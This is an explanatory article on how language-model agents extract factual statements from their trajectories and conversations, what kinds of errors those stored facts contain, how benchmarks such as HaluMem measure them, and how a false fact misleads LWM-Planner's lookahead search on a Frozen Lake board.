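# Errors in the facts that language-model agents learn, and how those facts are checked and withdrawn

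## How an agent learns facts and plans with them

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a description of the current situation, the model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and includes the result in the next description. These agents write software, operate web browsers and play text games. Many begin each task with no memory of the last one. Others keep notes, some of which are short factual statements about the agent's surroundings. A language model writes these statements from the record of what happened, and the agent plans with them from then on.

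This lets an agent improve between attempts without anyone retraining the model. But the planner treats the statements as true. If the model misreads the record, every later plan that involves that point starts from a false premise, and the error can persist long after the attempt that produced it. Most research on how often this happens, and on how to catch and withdraw the false statements, dates from 2025 and 2026.

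GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, already uses the technique, storing facts about a code repository as it works. GitHub (2026) gives the example that a version number must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation. In March 2026, GitHub announced that the feature would be on for Pro and Pro+ subscribers unless they opted out (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

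### Agents, trajectories and world models

One attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. The record of an episode is its trajectory. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write a trajectory as

τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, s_T)

where s is the true state of the environment at each step, o is what the agent observes of it, and a is the action. The version an agent can actually store has the observations and actions, usually with the rewards and the final outcome, but not the true states. An agent in a kitchen observes the counter in front of it and does not observe the inside of the closed cupboard. Memory helps because an earlier observation can fill in what the current one leaves out.

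A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict what an action will do. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a world model as taking a state and an action and predicting the next state, while the agent itself takes a goal and an observation and selects an action. They also rank world models by capability. The simplest predict a single step, stronger ones chain steps into a simulated future, and the strongest revise themselves when their predictions fail, with each revision validated before the next deployment.

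A language model can fill this role without special machinery. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's current action, and applies the idea to settings including terminals, web pages and phone screens. A general-purpose model lacks details about the particular environment it is in, and learned facts supply them.

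### The frozen lake

The clearest worked case is LWM-Planner, an agent that Holt, Luyten and colleagues built for *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2026). They tested it on tasks including a text version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent has to cross a square grid from the start to the goal. Some squares are solid ice and others are holes. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +1 and falling into a hole earns −1, and either one ends the episode. Every other move earns 0. On a 4×4 grid, an episode lasts at most 24 moves.

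Squares carry the coordinates (row, column), counting from zero at the top left. The board in the paper's case study looks like this, with S for start, G for goal, H for hole and a dot for ice:

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
row 0      S       .       H       H
row 1      H       .       .       H
row 2      H       H       .       .
row 3      H       H       H       G
```

The agent never sees this map. After each move it receives one line of text, such as "You are at (0, 1) on ice", which describes only the square it is on. It also has a written description of the rules, which gives the grid size, the start and goal positions, the density of holes, and a guarantee that a safe path exists. The program that generates the boards lays a safe path first and then turns each remaining square into a hole with a probability of 0.9. On this board all nine squares off the path became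 holes, so the only six-move route that works is right, down, right, down, right, down.

An agent can observe a hole only by falling into it, so one that forgets its falls will repeat them. ReAct, a simpler agent, reasons before each action but keeps only a short window of recent history. It played 83 episodes on this board without reaching the goal, and it kept falling into the hole directly below the start.

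### One pass through the loop

LWM-Planner starts with an empty list of facts and plays an episode. In Episode 0, its first move was down from the start into the hole at (1,0), which ended the episode.

Next, a language model extracts facts from the trajectory. The main experiments used GPT-4o throughout, which is now an old model. The prompt contains the description of the environment, the outcome and total reward, a numbered list of every observation, action, reward and next observation, and the facts already on the list. The instructions are to return "minimal new atomic facts". A fact qualifies if having it at the beginning of the episode would have improved the model's prediction of the next reward or the next state's value. The facts should be as short as possible, should not repeat the list, and should suit other agents that will read them when making decisions. If there is nothing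 new, the model returns an empty list. After Episode 0, it returned one line, "(1,0) is a hole."

Holt and colleagues describe "atomic" as an operational term. An atomic fact is a minimal useful statement in ordinary text, and it does not rely on a fixed vocabulary or formal logic.

A filter then replays the finished episode and keeps a candidate fact only if it improves the simulator's predictions. In an optional compression step, the model next receives the whole list with a second prompt to drop duplicates and anything the environment description already covers, while keeping all the distinct knowledge. This compression is a mild case of consolidation, the rewriting of many stored experiences or facts into fewer, more general ones. The list holds at most 200 facts in the reported runs.

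The next episode begins with a frozen copy of the list. Nothing the agent observes during an episode changes its facts until that episode is over, although recent observations do reach the planner through a separate short history. The progress on the case-study board was quick:

| Episode | What happened | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell at (1,0) | (1,0) is a hole |
| 1 | Fell at (2,1) | (2,1) is a hole |
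| 2 | Fell at (0,2) | (0,2) is a hole |
| 3 | Fell at (1,3) | (1,3) is a hole |
| 4 | Reached the goal in six moves | Five squares are ice; (3,3) is the goal |
| 5 | Fell at (3,2) | (3,2) is a hole |
| 6 | Reached the goal in six moves | (0,0) is the start; (0,0) is ice |
| 7 | Reached the goal in six moves | (0,3), (3,0) and (3,1) are holes |

Episode 5 shows that the agent's list of facts can still be incomplete after a success. The agent had already walked the safe route once, but it had no fact about (3,2), which is as close to the goal as the safe square at (2,3).

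### Searching ahead with the facts

Before every real move, LWM-Planner runs a small search using one language model throughout. The model proposes up to four actions from the current square and simulates each one by predicting the next observation, the immediate reward and whether the episode ends. It repeats this from each predicted square to a depth of three moves, where it estimates how much reward is still to come. Every prompt includes the fact list and runs at temperature 0, which makes the model's output as repeatable as possible.

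The planner scores an action with

Q(oₜ, aᵢ) = r′ − λ + γ V̂(o′)

Here oₜ is the current observation and aᵢ is the action being considered. The simulator predicts the immediate reward r′ and the next observation o′. V̂(o′) is the estimated reward still to come after reaching o′. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these runs, makes a later reward count slightly less than an earlier one. The step penalty λ favours short routes; it is 0.02 in the paper's table of defaults and 0.01 in its sample configuration. If the search continues past o′, V̂(o′) is the highest Q among the actions available there, so the scores of later actions contribute to the score of the action being considered. If the simulator predicts that the episode ends, V̂ is zero.

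When the agent is at (0,1) with "(0,2) is a hole" on its list, the simulator should predict that moving right gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so Q = −1 − 0.02 + 0 = −1.02. If the agent moves down, the search can continue through (1,1) and (1,2) to (2,2), where it reaches the depth limit. The goal is two moves from there, so a correct estimate of the remaining reward is 0.99. Passing that back through three moves gives 0.96 at (1,2), 0.93 at (1,1), and a Q of about 0.90 for moving down. The planner picks the highest score, so the agent moves down. In Episode 2, before the fact was on the list, the agent moved right from this square and fell.

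The planner executes only the first move of the plan it rates highest, observes the result, and searches again. With four actions per square and a search depth of three, the paper's formulas give 21 calls for proposals, 84 for simulations and 64 for value estimates, or 169 for one real move if no repeated calls are reused. Every call includes the fact list, which is why a few good facts help so much and why the list's quality matters. On this kind of board, LWM-Planner collected far more reward than agents that searched without facts.

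### What counts as a learned fact

A learned fact is a short statement about the environment that a language model extracted from a trajectory, document or conversation, and that the agent keeps for later use. The agent keeps these facts in a fact store. In LWM-Planner the fact store is a plain list of text strings; other systems use databases or graphs.

This definition does not require the statement to be true, although the theoretical part of the paper does. There, Holt and colleagues define the fact set of a state as the statements that are true in that state, and derive their performance bounds for an idealised agent with such a set. The working system has no access to the truth, so its list contains whatever strings the model wrote and the later steps let through. The authors present the theory as motivation and offer no guarantee.

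The extraction after episode 7 added holes at (0,3), (3,0) and (3,1), although the agent had not yet visited those squares. The model probably guessed. The rules state that nearly every square off the safe path is a hole, so these were good guesses, and all three were right. But the list records "(0,3) is a hole" in the same way as "(0,2) is a hole", which the agent had learned by falling in. The extraction prompt asks the model for its reasoning, but the list stores only the statements, so the provenance of each fact, the record of which observations or other facts it came from, is lost. By contrast, each entry in Copilot's format has a field for the fact, a field for the reason it matters, and citations to the specific lines of code that support it.

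A stale fact is one that was true when the agent stored it but has since become false. True facts about this board cannot go stale because the holes never move, but "the mug is in the cupboard" can. A derived fact depends on other stored facts, as a stored summary or plan also may. For example, "the safe route starts right, down, right" would be a derived fact because it depends on the entries for three squares.

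Learned facts are easy to confuse with raw memories of an episode. The survey by Hu and colleagues distinguishes stored cases, which retain what happened, from factual memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms borrowed from psychology, with episodic memory for timestamped past events and semantic memory for facts about the world. The line "at (0,1), moved right, reward −1, now at (0,2) on hole" is a memory of an event, and unless it was logged incorrectly, it stays true however the lake changes later. "(0,2) is a hole" also applies to the next episode, so it is useful for prediction but can be false. In practice the boundary is blurred, since many systems log events first and gradually condense them.

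An instruction on how to act also differs from a fact. Reflexion, another agent that Holt and colleagues ran on the board, writes itself a short lesson after each episode. After falling at (0,2), it wrote a lesson against moving right from (0,1). The advice was sound but covers only one approach to the hole, and an agent at (1,2) can fall into the same hole by moving up. The fact that (0,2) is a hole covers both approaches, and a simulator can use it directly to predict a reward of −1. Reflexion fell into (0,2) again in Episode 7 despite the lesson, which Holt and colleagues attribute to lessons that are too general or to a memory that holds only five of them. Looking at the square once is enough to check the fact, but judging the advice requires considering the goal and the alternatives.

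Finally, an agent has knowledge in its model's weights, the numbers set during training. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), language models may pick up implicit knowledge of how environments behave, including the results of actions, just by learning to predict sequences. Frozen Lake may well have been in GPT-4o's training data, and the model needs no episode to work out that holes are bad. But it cannot have learned where the holes are on a newly generated board. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) contrasts such knowledge with an external store, which a system can update immediately and trace to its sources. A wrong line in a text list is easy to find and delete, at least in principle, but a model's weights don't hold facts as separate sentences that someone could delete.

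That advantage helps only if a person or process notices that the line is wrong. In their paper's ethics appendix, Holt and colleagues warn that if the extractor produces incorrect facts or misinterprets the trajectory, the agent's world model and subsequent planning can become flawed. The resulting behaviour could be "suboptimal or even detrimental", particularly in safety-critical applications. They add that "mechanisms for fact validation and retraction may be necessary for robust real-world deployment". Validation is a test that a fact must pass before it may influence predictions or actions. Retraction means that the system stops using a fact as currently true, whether or not it keeps the text for the record. LWM-Planner has a limited version of each, in the filter and in a rule that discards a fact when observations in the following episode contradict it. Holt and colleagues leave validation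 against the environment itself to future work.

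## What can be wrong with an extracted fact, and how often it is

A learned fact begins as a hypothesis. Holt and colleagues describe LWM-Planner's extraction step as abductive reasoning, in which the model works backwards from what happened to a possible explanation, concentrating on events that the existing facts predicted badly. The table shows several ways this can go wrong, using made-up examples of an agent in a text simulation of a house.

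| Error | What happened | What the agent stored |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | The agent never opened cupboard 2 | "Cupboard 2 holds plates" |
| Misread | The drawer was closed but not locked | "The drawer is locked" |
| Wrong speaker or object | The red key opened the cellar and the brass key did not | "The brass key opens the cellar" |
| Too general | The oven burned bread on its highest setting | "The oven burns bread" |
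| Omitted | The tap ran only after the agent opened a valve | Nothing about the valve |
| Stale | The mug was in cupboard 1, and someone later moved it | "The mug is in cupboard 1" |

A misread fact, unlike an invented one, is based on a real observation that the model interpreted wrongly. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) describe several misreadings in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. They were testing Pinductor, a method in which a language model uses recorded trajectories to write a program that simulates an environment. In one experiment, they showed the model only the actions and resulting observations from a set of small games, with no description, and asked it what the world contained. In an empty room, the model took the marker for the agent's own position to be a fixed object. In a game called Corners, it confused the agent with the goal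 in most runs.

Mix-ups like that are hard to spot because each part of the stored statement is familiar and only the pairing is wrong. In conversations, the mix-up is often about who said what. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant claims to remember the user's supportive friends Linda and Mark. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the memory system then stores Mark, whom only the assistant had mentioned.

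A fact is too general when it lacks a condition it needs to be true. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) found one in an agent they tested on simulated apps. The apps return long lists one page at a time, and the agent had learned from several episodes to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. That works only if the agent knows the limit. It assumed 20, but the default was 5, so a full first page of 5 items looked like the last page. The agent missed the later pages and failed a task it had passed without the rule. Jayaram and colleagues reworded the rule by hand so that the agent sets the page limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty. A system can also drop a condition later, when it rewrites stored facts.

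An omitted fact is not in the store, so it cannot be inspected there. LWM-Planner fell into the hole at (3,2) because the hole was missing from its list, though everything on the list was true. A fact goes stale when the world changes after the agent has stored it, so more careful extraction would not prevent this error.

### False from the start, or false since

In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished belief revision, which takes in new information about a world that has not changed, from belief update, which changes beliefs to match a world that has changed.

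The same new sentence can have different consequences depending on whether the world has changed. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent knows that exactly one of the mug and the bowl is in the cupboard, then learns that the mug is there. If it learned this by looking, nothing has moved, so the bowl must be somewhere else. If it learned this because someone has just put the mug in, the bowl may be there too, because the either-or statement only described the cupboard before the change.

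Misread facts and outdated facts also need different repairs. Suppose the store contains "the drawer is locked" and the agent finds the drawer open. If the original entry was a misreading, it was never true. Every conclusion the agent drew from it is suspect, and other facts from the same extraction are worth rechecking. If someone unlocked the drawer last night, the earlier conclusions still hold, and the entry needs only an end date. An agent that mistakes a misreading for a change will keep a false record that the drawer used to be locked. An agent that mistakes a change for a misreading will discard good evidence and may come to distrust a reliable source. The agent cannot tell which of the two happened from the open drawer alone, and noticing the conflict is a separate problem.

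### Facts that fit the categories badly

Whether a fact is true is separate from whether the record supports it. LWM-Planner's guess about the hole at (0,3) was unsupported but true. Six and colleagues found an unsupported rule that was false in their study of Block, a game in which a gripper moves along a row of block stacks. In the real game, the gripper stays where it is if the agent pushes it past the end of the row. In some of the programs the language model wrote, it reappeared at the other end. None of the 780 steps in the demonstrations pushed the gripper against the edge, so both rules fitted the data equally well. After learning from the demonstrations, two of ten runs had the wrong rule and eight had the right one. The eight had no better evidence for their rule, so comparing the rules with the record would not have shown which was right.

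A fact can also be true of one episode but not of the environment. In a simulation that rearranges the house for every task, "the mug is in cupboard 1" can be correct during one task and useless in the next. It is better to class this fact as too general than as stale, because it lacks the condition "in this episode". An agent that treated it as stale would replace it with the mug's new position and make the same mistake again after the next task. If the house keeps its layout between tasks, the same sentence is a good fact, so an extractor has to know what carries over.

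One remedy is to keep such details out of general rules. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated environments from recorded agent runs. The paper includes a prompt for a model that reviews proposed rules. The prompt forbids a rule's conditions from including episode identifiers, or file names or contents specific to one episode. It also forbids narrowing a rule to a single observed command to avoid a counterexample.

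An agent can also learn a false rule from a chance event. For example, it might submit a large order, lose the connection by chance, and record that the shop rejects large orders. The rule is false even though the log is accurate, and the agent cannot tell from a single trajectory how often the same action would have turned out differently. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which studies whether agents carry chance outcomes into later decisions through the lessons they write, cites earlier work in which run-to-run variation and evaluator errors produced spurious memories.

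Much of the literature calls all these errors hallucinations and sorts them by where they arise. In their September 2025 survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues distinguish five types: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication between agents. Under this scheme, a misread camera image is a perception error, and a bad summary of a correct observation is a memorization error. Among the causes they list for memorization errors are summaries that are too general or omit crucial details, and limited storage that pushes out important but rarely used information.

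Under the survey's definition, a memorization hallucination occurs when an agent assumes that its memory is reliable without checking it, and then acts on outdated, fabricated or mixed-up content. A false entry that the agent checks and rejects would not count. This definition suits a study of behaviour, but measuring extraction errors requires counting every false entry, whether or not the agent uses it.

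### How HaluMem measures errors

The most detailed counts come from HaluMem, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and revised in January 2026. It tests memory systems, which extract facts about a user from conversations with an AI assistant and supply them in later conversations. HaluMem checks extraction, updating and question answering separately. Earlier benchmarks mostly asked questions at the end, so a wrong answer didn't show whether the system had never stored the fact, had failed to update it, or had stored it correctly and answered badly.

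Chen and colleagues started with the facts and built the conversations from them. They first created 20 fictional users, each with a fixed background, a current situation (such as job, health and relationships) and six to eight preferences. They then planned how each life would change over 10 to 20 years and turned the plan into a series of events, such as a promotion or a new taste in food. They derived short reference memories from each event, along with a dialogue in which those memories come up. Finally, they created 3,467 questions with answers linked to the memories that support them.

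The result contains 14,948 reference memories, of which 9,116 concern the user's traits and habits, 4,550 concern events and 1,282 concern relationships. The benchmark labels 3,122 memories as updates. Chen and colleagues planted 2,648 distractors, which are false but plausible statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. Eight human annotators checked the reference memories and questions in 700 sessions, more than half the total, and judged 95.7% correct.

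In the medium version, each user's history is about 160,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The long version keeps the same reference memories and questions but pads each history to about a million tokens with unrelated exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics.

A memory system reads the sessions in order. After each session that has reference memories, GPT-4o compares what the system stored with what it should have stored. The two basic measures are

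Recall = N_correct / N_should

Accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

In the first formula, N_should is the number of reference memories for the session, and N_correct is how many of them the system captured. Low recall means many omissions. In the second, N is the number of entries the system stored, and s is GPT-4o's score for each entry. An entry gets full marks if the dialogue or the reference memories support every part of it, partial marks if they support only some of it, and zero if they support none. Inventions, misreadings and wrong attributions therefore all lower accuracy.

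Chen and colleagues also report weighted recall, which gives more weight to important memories and half credit to partial matches. False memory resistance is the share of distractors that the system ignored. For updates and questions, they report the shares that the system got right, got wrong and missed.

### What HaluMem found

These are the results for the medium set, in per cent. Target precision is accuracy on only the entries whose topics the reference memories cover.

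| System | Recall | Accuracy | Target precision | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 87.2 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 92.2 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 86.3 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
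| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface does not list everything it stored from a session. None of the other systems reached 62% accuracy, and only MemOS exceeded 60% recall. MemOS stored far more than its competitors, about 72,000 entries on the medium set, which helps explain why it captured the most reference memories and also stored more than half of the distractors. Memobase ignored the most distractors but missed 85% of what it should have stored.

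Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates. A missed update leaves a stale fact only if the old version is in the store, so the result does not mean that half of their facts were stale. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to extraction failures, in which the system had never stored the old fact. The test also looks only at the ten stored memories that the system retrieves as most relevant, so a correct update that retrieval fails to find counts as missed. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength, because so few facts reached the update stage.

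The padding in the long set affected the memory systems very differently. Mem0's recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. MemOS's recall rose to 81.9%, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%. Supermemory's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 29.7%.

### Why target precision is so much higher than accuracy

Target precision on the medium set ranges from 86% to 92%, while accuracy is about 60% or less, because target precision excludes some entries that accuracy includes. GPT-4o breaks every stored entry into its smallest pieces of information and checks whether the reference memories have a matching field for each, such as "residence" or "food preference". The value need not match, so "Lives in Beijing" qualifies as a target entry even if the reference gives Shanghai, and it then loses marks for being wrong. If any piece has no matching field, the whole entry is excluded from target precision but still counts towards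 accuracy.

Suppose a session has ten reference memories, and a system stores eight entries. Five entries correctly capture five of the reference memories, and the other three are unsupported statements on unrelated topics. Recall is 5/10, or 50%. Accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%. Target precision is 5/5, or 100%, because it excludes the three unsupported entries.

The published counts imply that the extra entries had low accuracy. MemOS stored 71,793 entries on the medium set, of which 45,190 were target entries. For the overall accuracy to be 59.6%, the 26,603 extra entries must have averaged about 14%. The same calculation gives about 14% for Mem0, 11% for Supermemory and 4% for Memobase. On the long set, Supermemory's accuracy halved, nearly all because its extra entries rose from about 8,400 to 52,700. Its target precision fell only from 90% to 86%.

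So these systems were fairly reliable on topics that mattered to the benchmark, but very unreliable on everything else they recorded. Some of the extras may be harmless remarks that GPT-4o marked too strictly. But the scoring instructions allow an entry that only the dialogue supports, so a true but unimportant detail should have passed. HaluMem's F1 score combines recall with target precision, so it doesn't count the extras. MemOS gets an F1 of 79.7% on the medium set, even though over a third of its entries were mostly unsupported.

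### How far to trust the figures

HaluMem's conversations are synthetic and concern people's lives, jobs and tastes. GPT-4o helped to prepare the user profiles, wrote the answers to the questions and graded the systems. Human annotators checked the reference data, but that does not validate GPT-4o's grades. About 4% of the reference items they reviewed were wrong, so small differences between systems mean little. *Route to Remember* (2026) points out that each HaluMem question comes in the session that first makes it answerable. The benchmark therefore does not test how long a system retains a fact.

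HaluMem also has a conflict of interest, because some of the people who designed the benchmark also developed MemOS, one of the systems it tests. Several HaluMem authors work at MemTensor, the Shanghai company that makes MemOS and hosts its code, and both first authors also co-wrote the MemOS paper. MemOS scored best on eight of the twelve measures on the medium set. Chen and colleagues reported where MemOS did badly and published their data and code, so others can check the result.

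Newer extractors have scored much higher. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 88% to 97% and accuracy of 91% to 96% on the medium set for small models trained specifically to extract memories. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) reports 81% recall and 95% accuracy for a method called ProMem, and *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 91% recall on the long set. The accuracy of about 60% therefore applies to particular products in late 2025, and extraction from dialogue can be more accurate than that.

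MemReader's results call for some caution. Kang and colleagues also work at MemTensor, and they used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while their figures for competing systems match those that Chen and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o. MemReader ignored only 18% to 34% of the distractors, fewer than MemOS did. (Their table marks lower values as better on this measure, the reverse of HaluMem's definition.) It answered 56% to 59% of questions correctly, compared with 67% for MemOS. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports only 57% recall for its own method on the medium set, with 49% of updates missed.

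### Facts extracted from environments

HaluMem's percentages do not apply to an agent like LWM-Planner, which reads a simulator's log instead of a chat. No published study seems to have taken the plain-text facts an agent extracted from its trajectories and scored each one against the true environment. Three studies from 2026 come close, but each measures something slightly different.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had three annotators compare failed trajectories with the lessons that agents stored from them. The tasks came from ALFWorld (a text-based household), τ²-Bench (customer service) and WebShop (online shopping). Across the models and settings, the annotators found these errors:

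| Error in the lesson | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|
| Credited a harmful action as a success | 20–44% |
| Blamed the wrong cause, or an imaginary one | 25–53% |
| Lost conditions or gained false certainty | 20–35% |
| Gave harmful instructions for the future | 23–43% |

One update can have several of these errors, so the rows overlap. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent twenty steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In the lesson it stored, the agent praised the exhaustive search and recommended finishing one type of container before starting another.

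These rates come from unusually hard conditions. Zhao and colleagues used only tasks that the model had already failed three times, let it learn only from further failures, and did not tell it that it had failed. Many of the entries were instructions rather than facts about the environment. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B in ten of twelve comparisons that used the same learning method, but each kind of error appeared in roughly a fifth to two-fifths of its updates.

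Six and colleagues could check directly whether Pinductor's output was correct, because it is a program. They compared each program's rules with the real environment's for every possible combination of state and action. On the first attempt, 43 of 50 programs for an empty room matched exactly. When the room contained lava, only 5 of 50 did, and for the puzzle game MineSweeper none of 149 did. A single wrong rule prevents a match, so these are not error rates per fact. The model may also have recognised some of the games from its training data.

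In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) quizzed agents that had played text adventures. The game software holds a complete list of true facts, such as where the apple is and which key fits which lock, and Liu and colleagues turned these into 1,967 questions. If an agent had had no chance to learn the answer, the correct response was that it could not know. Overall scores ran from 46% to 60%. Agents did best on where things were (55% to 68%) and worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked (27% to 47%).

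Three of the agents' configurations used memory systems, including Mem0, and these often did no better than keeping the whole history in the prompt. With GLM-4.6, for instance, the full history scored 52% and Mem0 scored 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the memory systems lost details when they summarised. The quiz cannot confirm this, since a wrong answer might come from a bad entry, a missing one, or a good entry that the agent failed to use. But someone could check each stored entry against the game software's list of true facts.

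## How one false fact misleads a plan

A false entry in the fact store does no harm until the agent plans with it. LWM-Planner uses prompts to propose actions, simulate them and estimate the remaining reward. These prompts all present the entries as facts that help to predict rewards accurately, and none includes an instruction to consider whether an entry might be wrong. The frozen-lake board from the case study is small enough to trace how one false entry affects a plan from start to finish.

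### A hole recorded as ice

Suppose every entry in the list is correct except "(0,2) is ice", because that square is a hole. The agent is at (0,1), where the safe move is down.

The model proposes moving right as well as moving down, since the list contains no warning against moving right. It simulates moving right and predicts that the agent will be on ice at (0,2) with a reward of 0. The simulated route continues down to (1,2) and (2,2). The safe route also reaches (2,2) in three moves, so moving right scores about 0.90, the same as moving down.

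When scores tie, LWM-Planner takes the first of the tied actions, so whether the agent falls depends on the order in which the model listed them.

If the agent does fall, it receives −1 and an observation that it is on a hole at (0,2). Under Holt and colleagues' rule for contradicted facts, the entry should then disappear, and the next extraction can record the hole. The agent has lost one episode to the mistake. It is less clear how the agent detects the contradiction, because the paper's pseudocode for updating the list extracts new facts, merges them with the old ones and optionally compresses the result, with no separate step for finding contradictions.

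### Ice recorded as a hole

Suppose the list contains "(1,2) is a hole". The square is actually ice, and the only safe route crosses it. The agent already knows the real holes and has reached (1,1).

The simulator predicts that moving right will earn −1 and end the episode, so the move scores −1.02. Moving left or down leads into real holes and scores the same. The only other move is up, back to (0,1), where the agent has no better options. If the model estimates no further reward, three moves among the squares (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) score about −0.06 in total, from step penalties alone. This is better than −1.02, so the agent keeps moving among these squares until its 24 moves run out, and it earns nothing.

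The entry can also mislead the plan before the simulation starts, because the model reads it when proposing actions and may leave out the move to the right. This effect matters more in a household simulation, where dozens of actions may be available and the planner considers at most four. The entry also affects the estimates of remaining reward, since the goal now seems unreachable from every square that the agent can safely occupy.

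No later observation will contradict this entry, because the agent can find out that (1,2) is ice only by stepping on it, and it won't step there while it expects to lose a point. So the next episode starts with the same list and ends the same way. Holt and colleagues do not discuss this case. It is an inference from their rule, which discards a fact only when an observation contradicts it.

Each run in the paper lasts 300 moves, enough for a flawless agent to reach the goal 50 times. An agent with the false hole on its list would score zero at best. If it did not yet know where the real holes were, it would try the other squares, fall into the real holes and record them correctly. Each fall would make its list more accurate, but the agent would still be unable to reach the goal.

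The agent could still recover if the compression step dropped the false entry or the model ignored it. The written rules also guarantee that a safe path exists, so if the listed holes block every path from the start to the goal, at least one of them must be false. The model receives those rules in every prompt and could work this out, but it would still have to guess which hole was false. LWM-Planner has no step that sends the agent to check. Holt and colleagues acknowledge that their search mainly exploits what the agent already knows, and suggest deliberate exploration as an improvement.

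The extractor could easily list a safe square as a hole. It guessed about three unvisited squares in Episode 7 and added a fourth, (2,0), in Episode 11. By then the agent had found the safe path, so any square off it had a 90% chance of being a hole. A guess made before the agent found the path would have been much riskier. Of the 14 squares other than the start and goal, five are on the safe path and on average 8.1 of the other nine are holes, so a square picked at random is a hole only 58% of the time. Most of the wrong guesses would land on the safe path. The facts that Holt and colleagues planted to test their filter included a false "safe" and a false "goal" but no false "hole".

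A false entry that discourages an action can go uncorrected because the agent avoids the action that would reveal the error. An agent that wrongly believes a drawer is unlocked finds out when it pulls the handle, but one that wrongly believes the drawer is locked may never try. The harm depends on what the entry blocks, so a false record of a hole does no harm if the agent has no reason to visit that spot.

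### A bound on the lost reward

Holt and colleagues give a formula for how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect model:

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≲ 2ε_sim / (1 − γ) + ε_plan + (C₁ + C₂) δ_model / (1 − γ)²

V\*(s) is the expected reward from state s under the best possible behaviour, with later rewards discounted by γ. V^π(s) is what the agent gets by following its plan, so the left side is the loss. The symbol ≲ marks an approximate upper limit, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

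- The abstraction error, ε_sim, measures how much rewards and next states can differ between situations that the facts fail to tell apart. If the list has no entry for (3,2), the agent cannot distinguish the real board from one where that square is safe.
- The planning error, ε_plan, is how far the chosen plan falls short of the best plan under the agent's own model. Stopping the search after three moves can cause this.
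- The model error, δ_model, measures how wrong the agent's predictions of the next state and reward are for a single step.

An omitted fact adds to the abstraction error. A theory whose fact sets contain only true statements does not obviously account for a false fact. In practice, a false fact makes the simulator predict the wrong outcome, which is model error.

Model error is the only term divided by (1 − γ)², because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect all the reward the agent expects from that state onwards, and the agent can repeat the error at every step. With rewards between −1 and 1, future reward can be as large as 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An error of size δ in the next-state prediction can therefore lead to a loss of about δ/(1 − γ). The discounted number of steps is also 1/(1 − γ), so repeating the error at every step gives a total of about δ/(1 − γ)².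 An error in the predicted reward alone affects only that step's reward, so even when repeated it adds up to only δ/(1 − γ).

This part of the formula is based on the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It likewise notes that errors about the reward are less severe than errors about the next state.

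Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, the two constants add up to 2, and the model error is only 0.01. The model-error term is then 0.02/(1 − γ)²:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Lowest to highest possible value | Width of that range | Model-error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | −10 to 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | −20 to 20 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | −100 to 100 | 200 | 200 |

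At a discount of 0.9, the formula limits the loss from model error to a tenth of the range. At 0.99, LWM-Planner's default, the limit is as wide as the range, so it is uninformative. Even an agent that always chose the worst action would satisfy it. In Frozen Lake, the limit is uninformative even at 0.9, because an episode gives a reward at most once. The actual range is therefore only 2 wide, and the limit at 0.9 is already 2.

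*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original simulation lemma is quite loose and becomes uninformative at the high discount factors researchers often use. It derives the tightest possible version.

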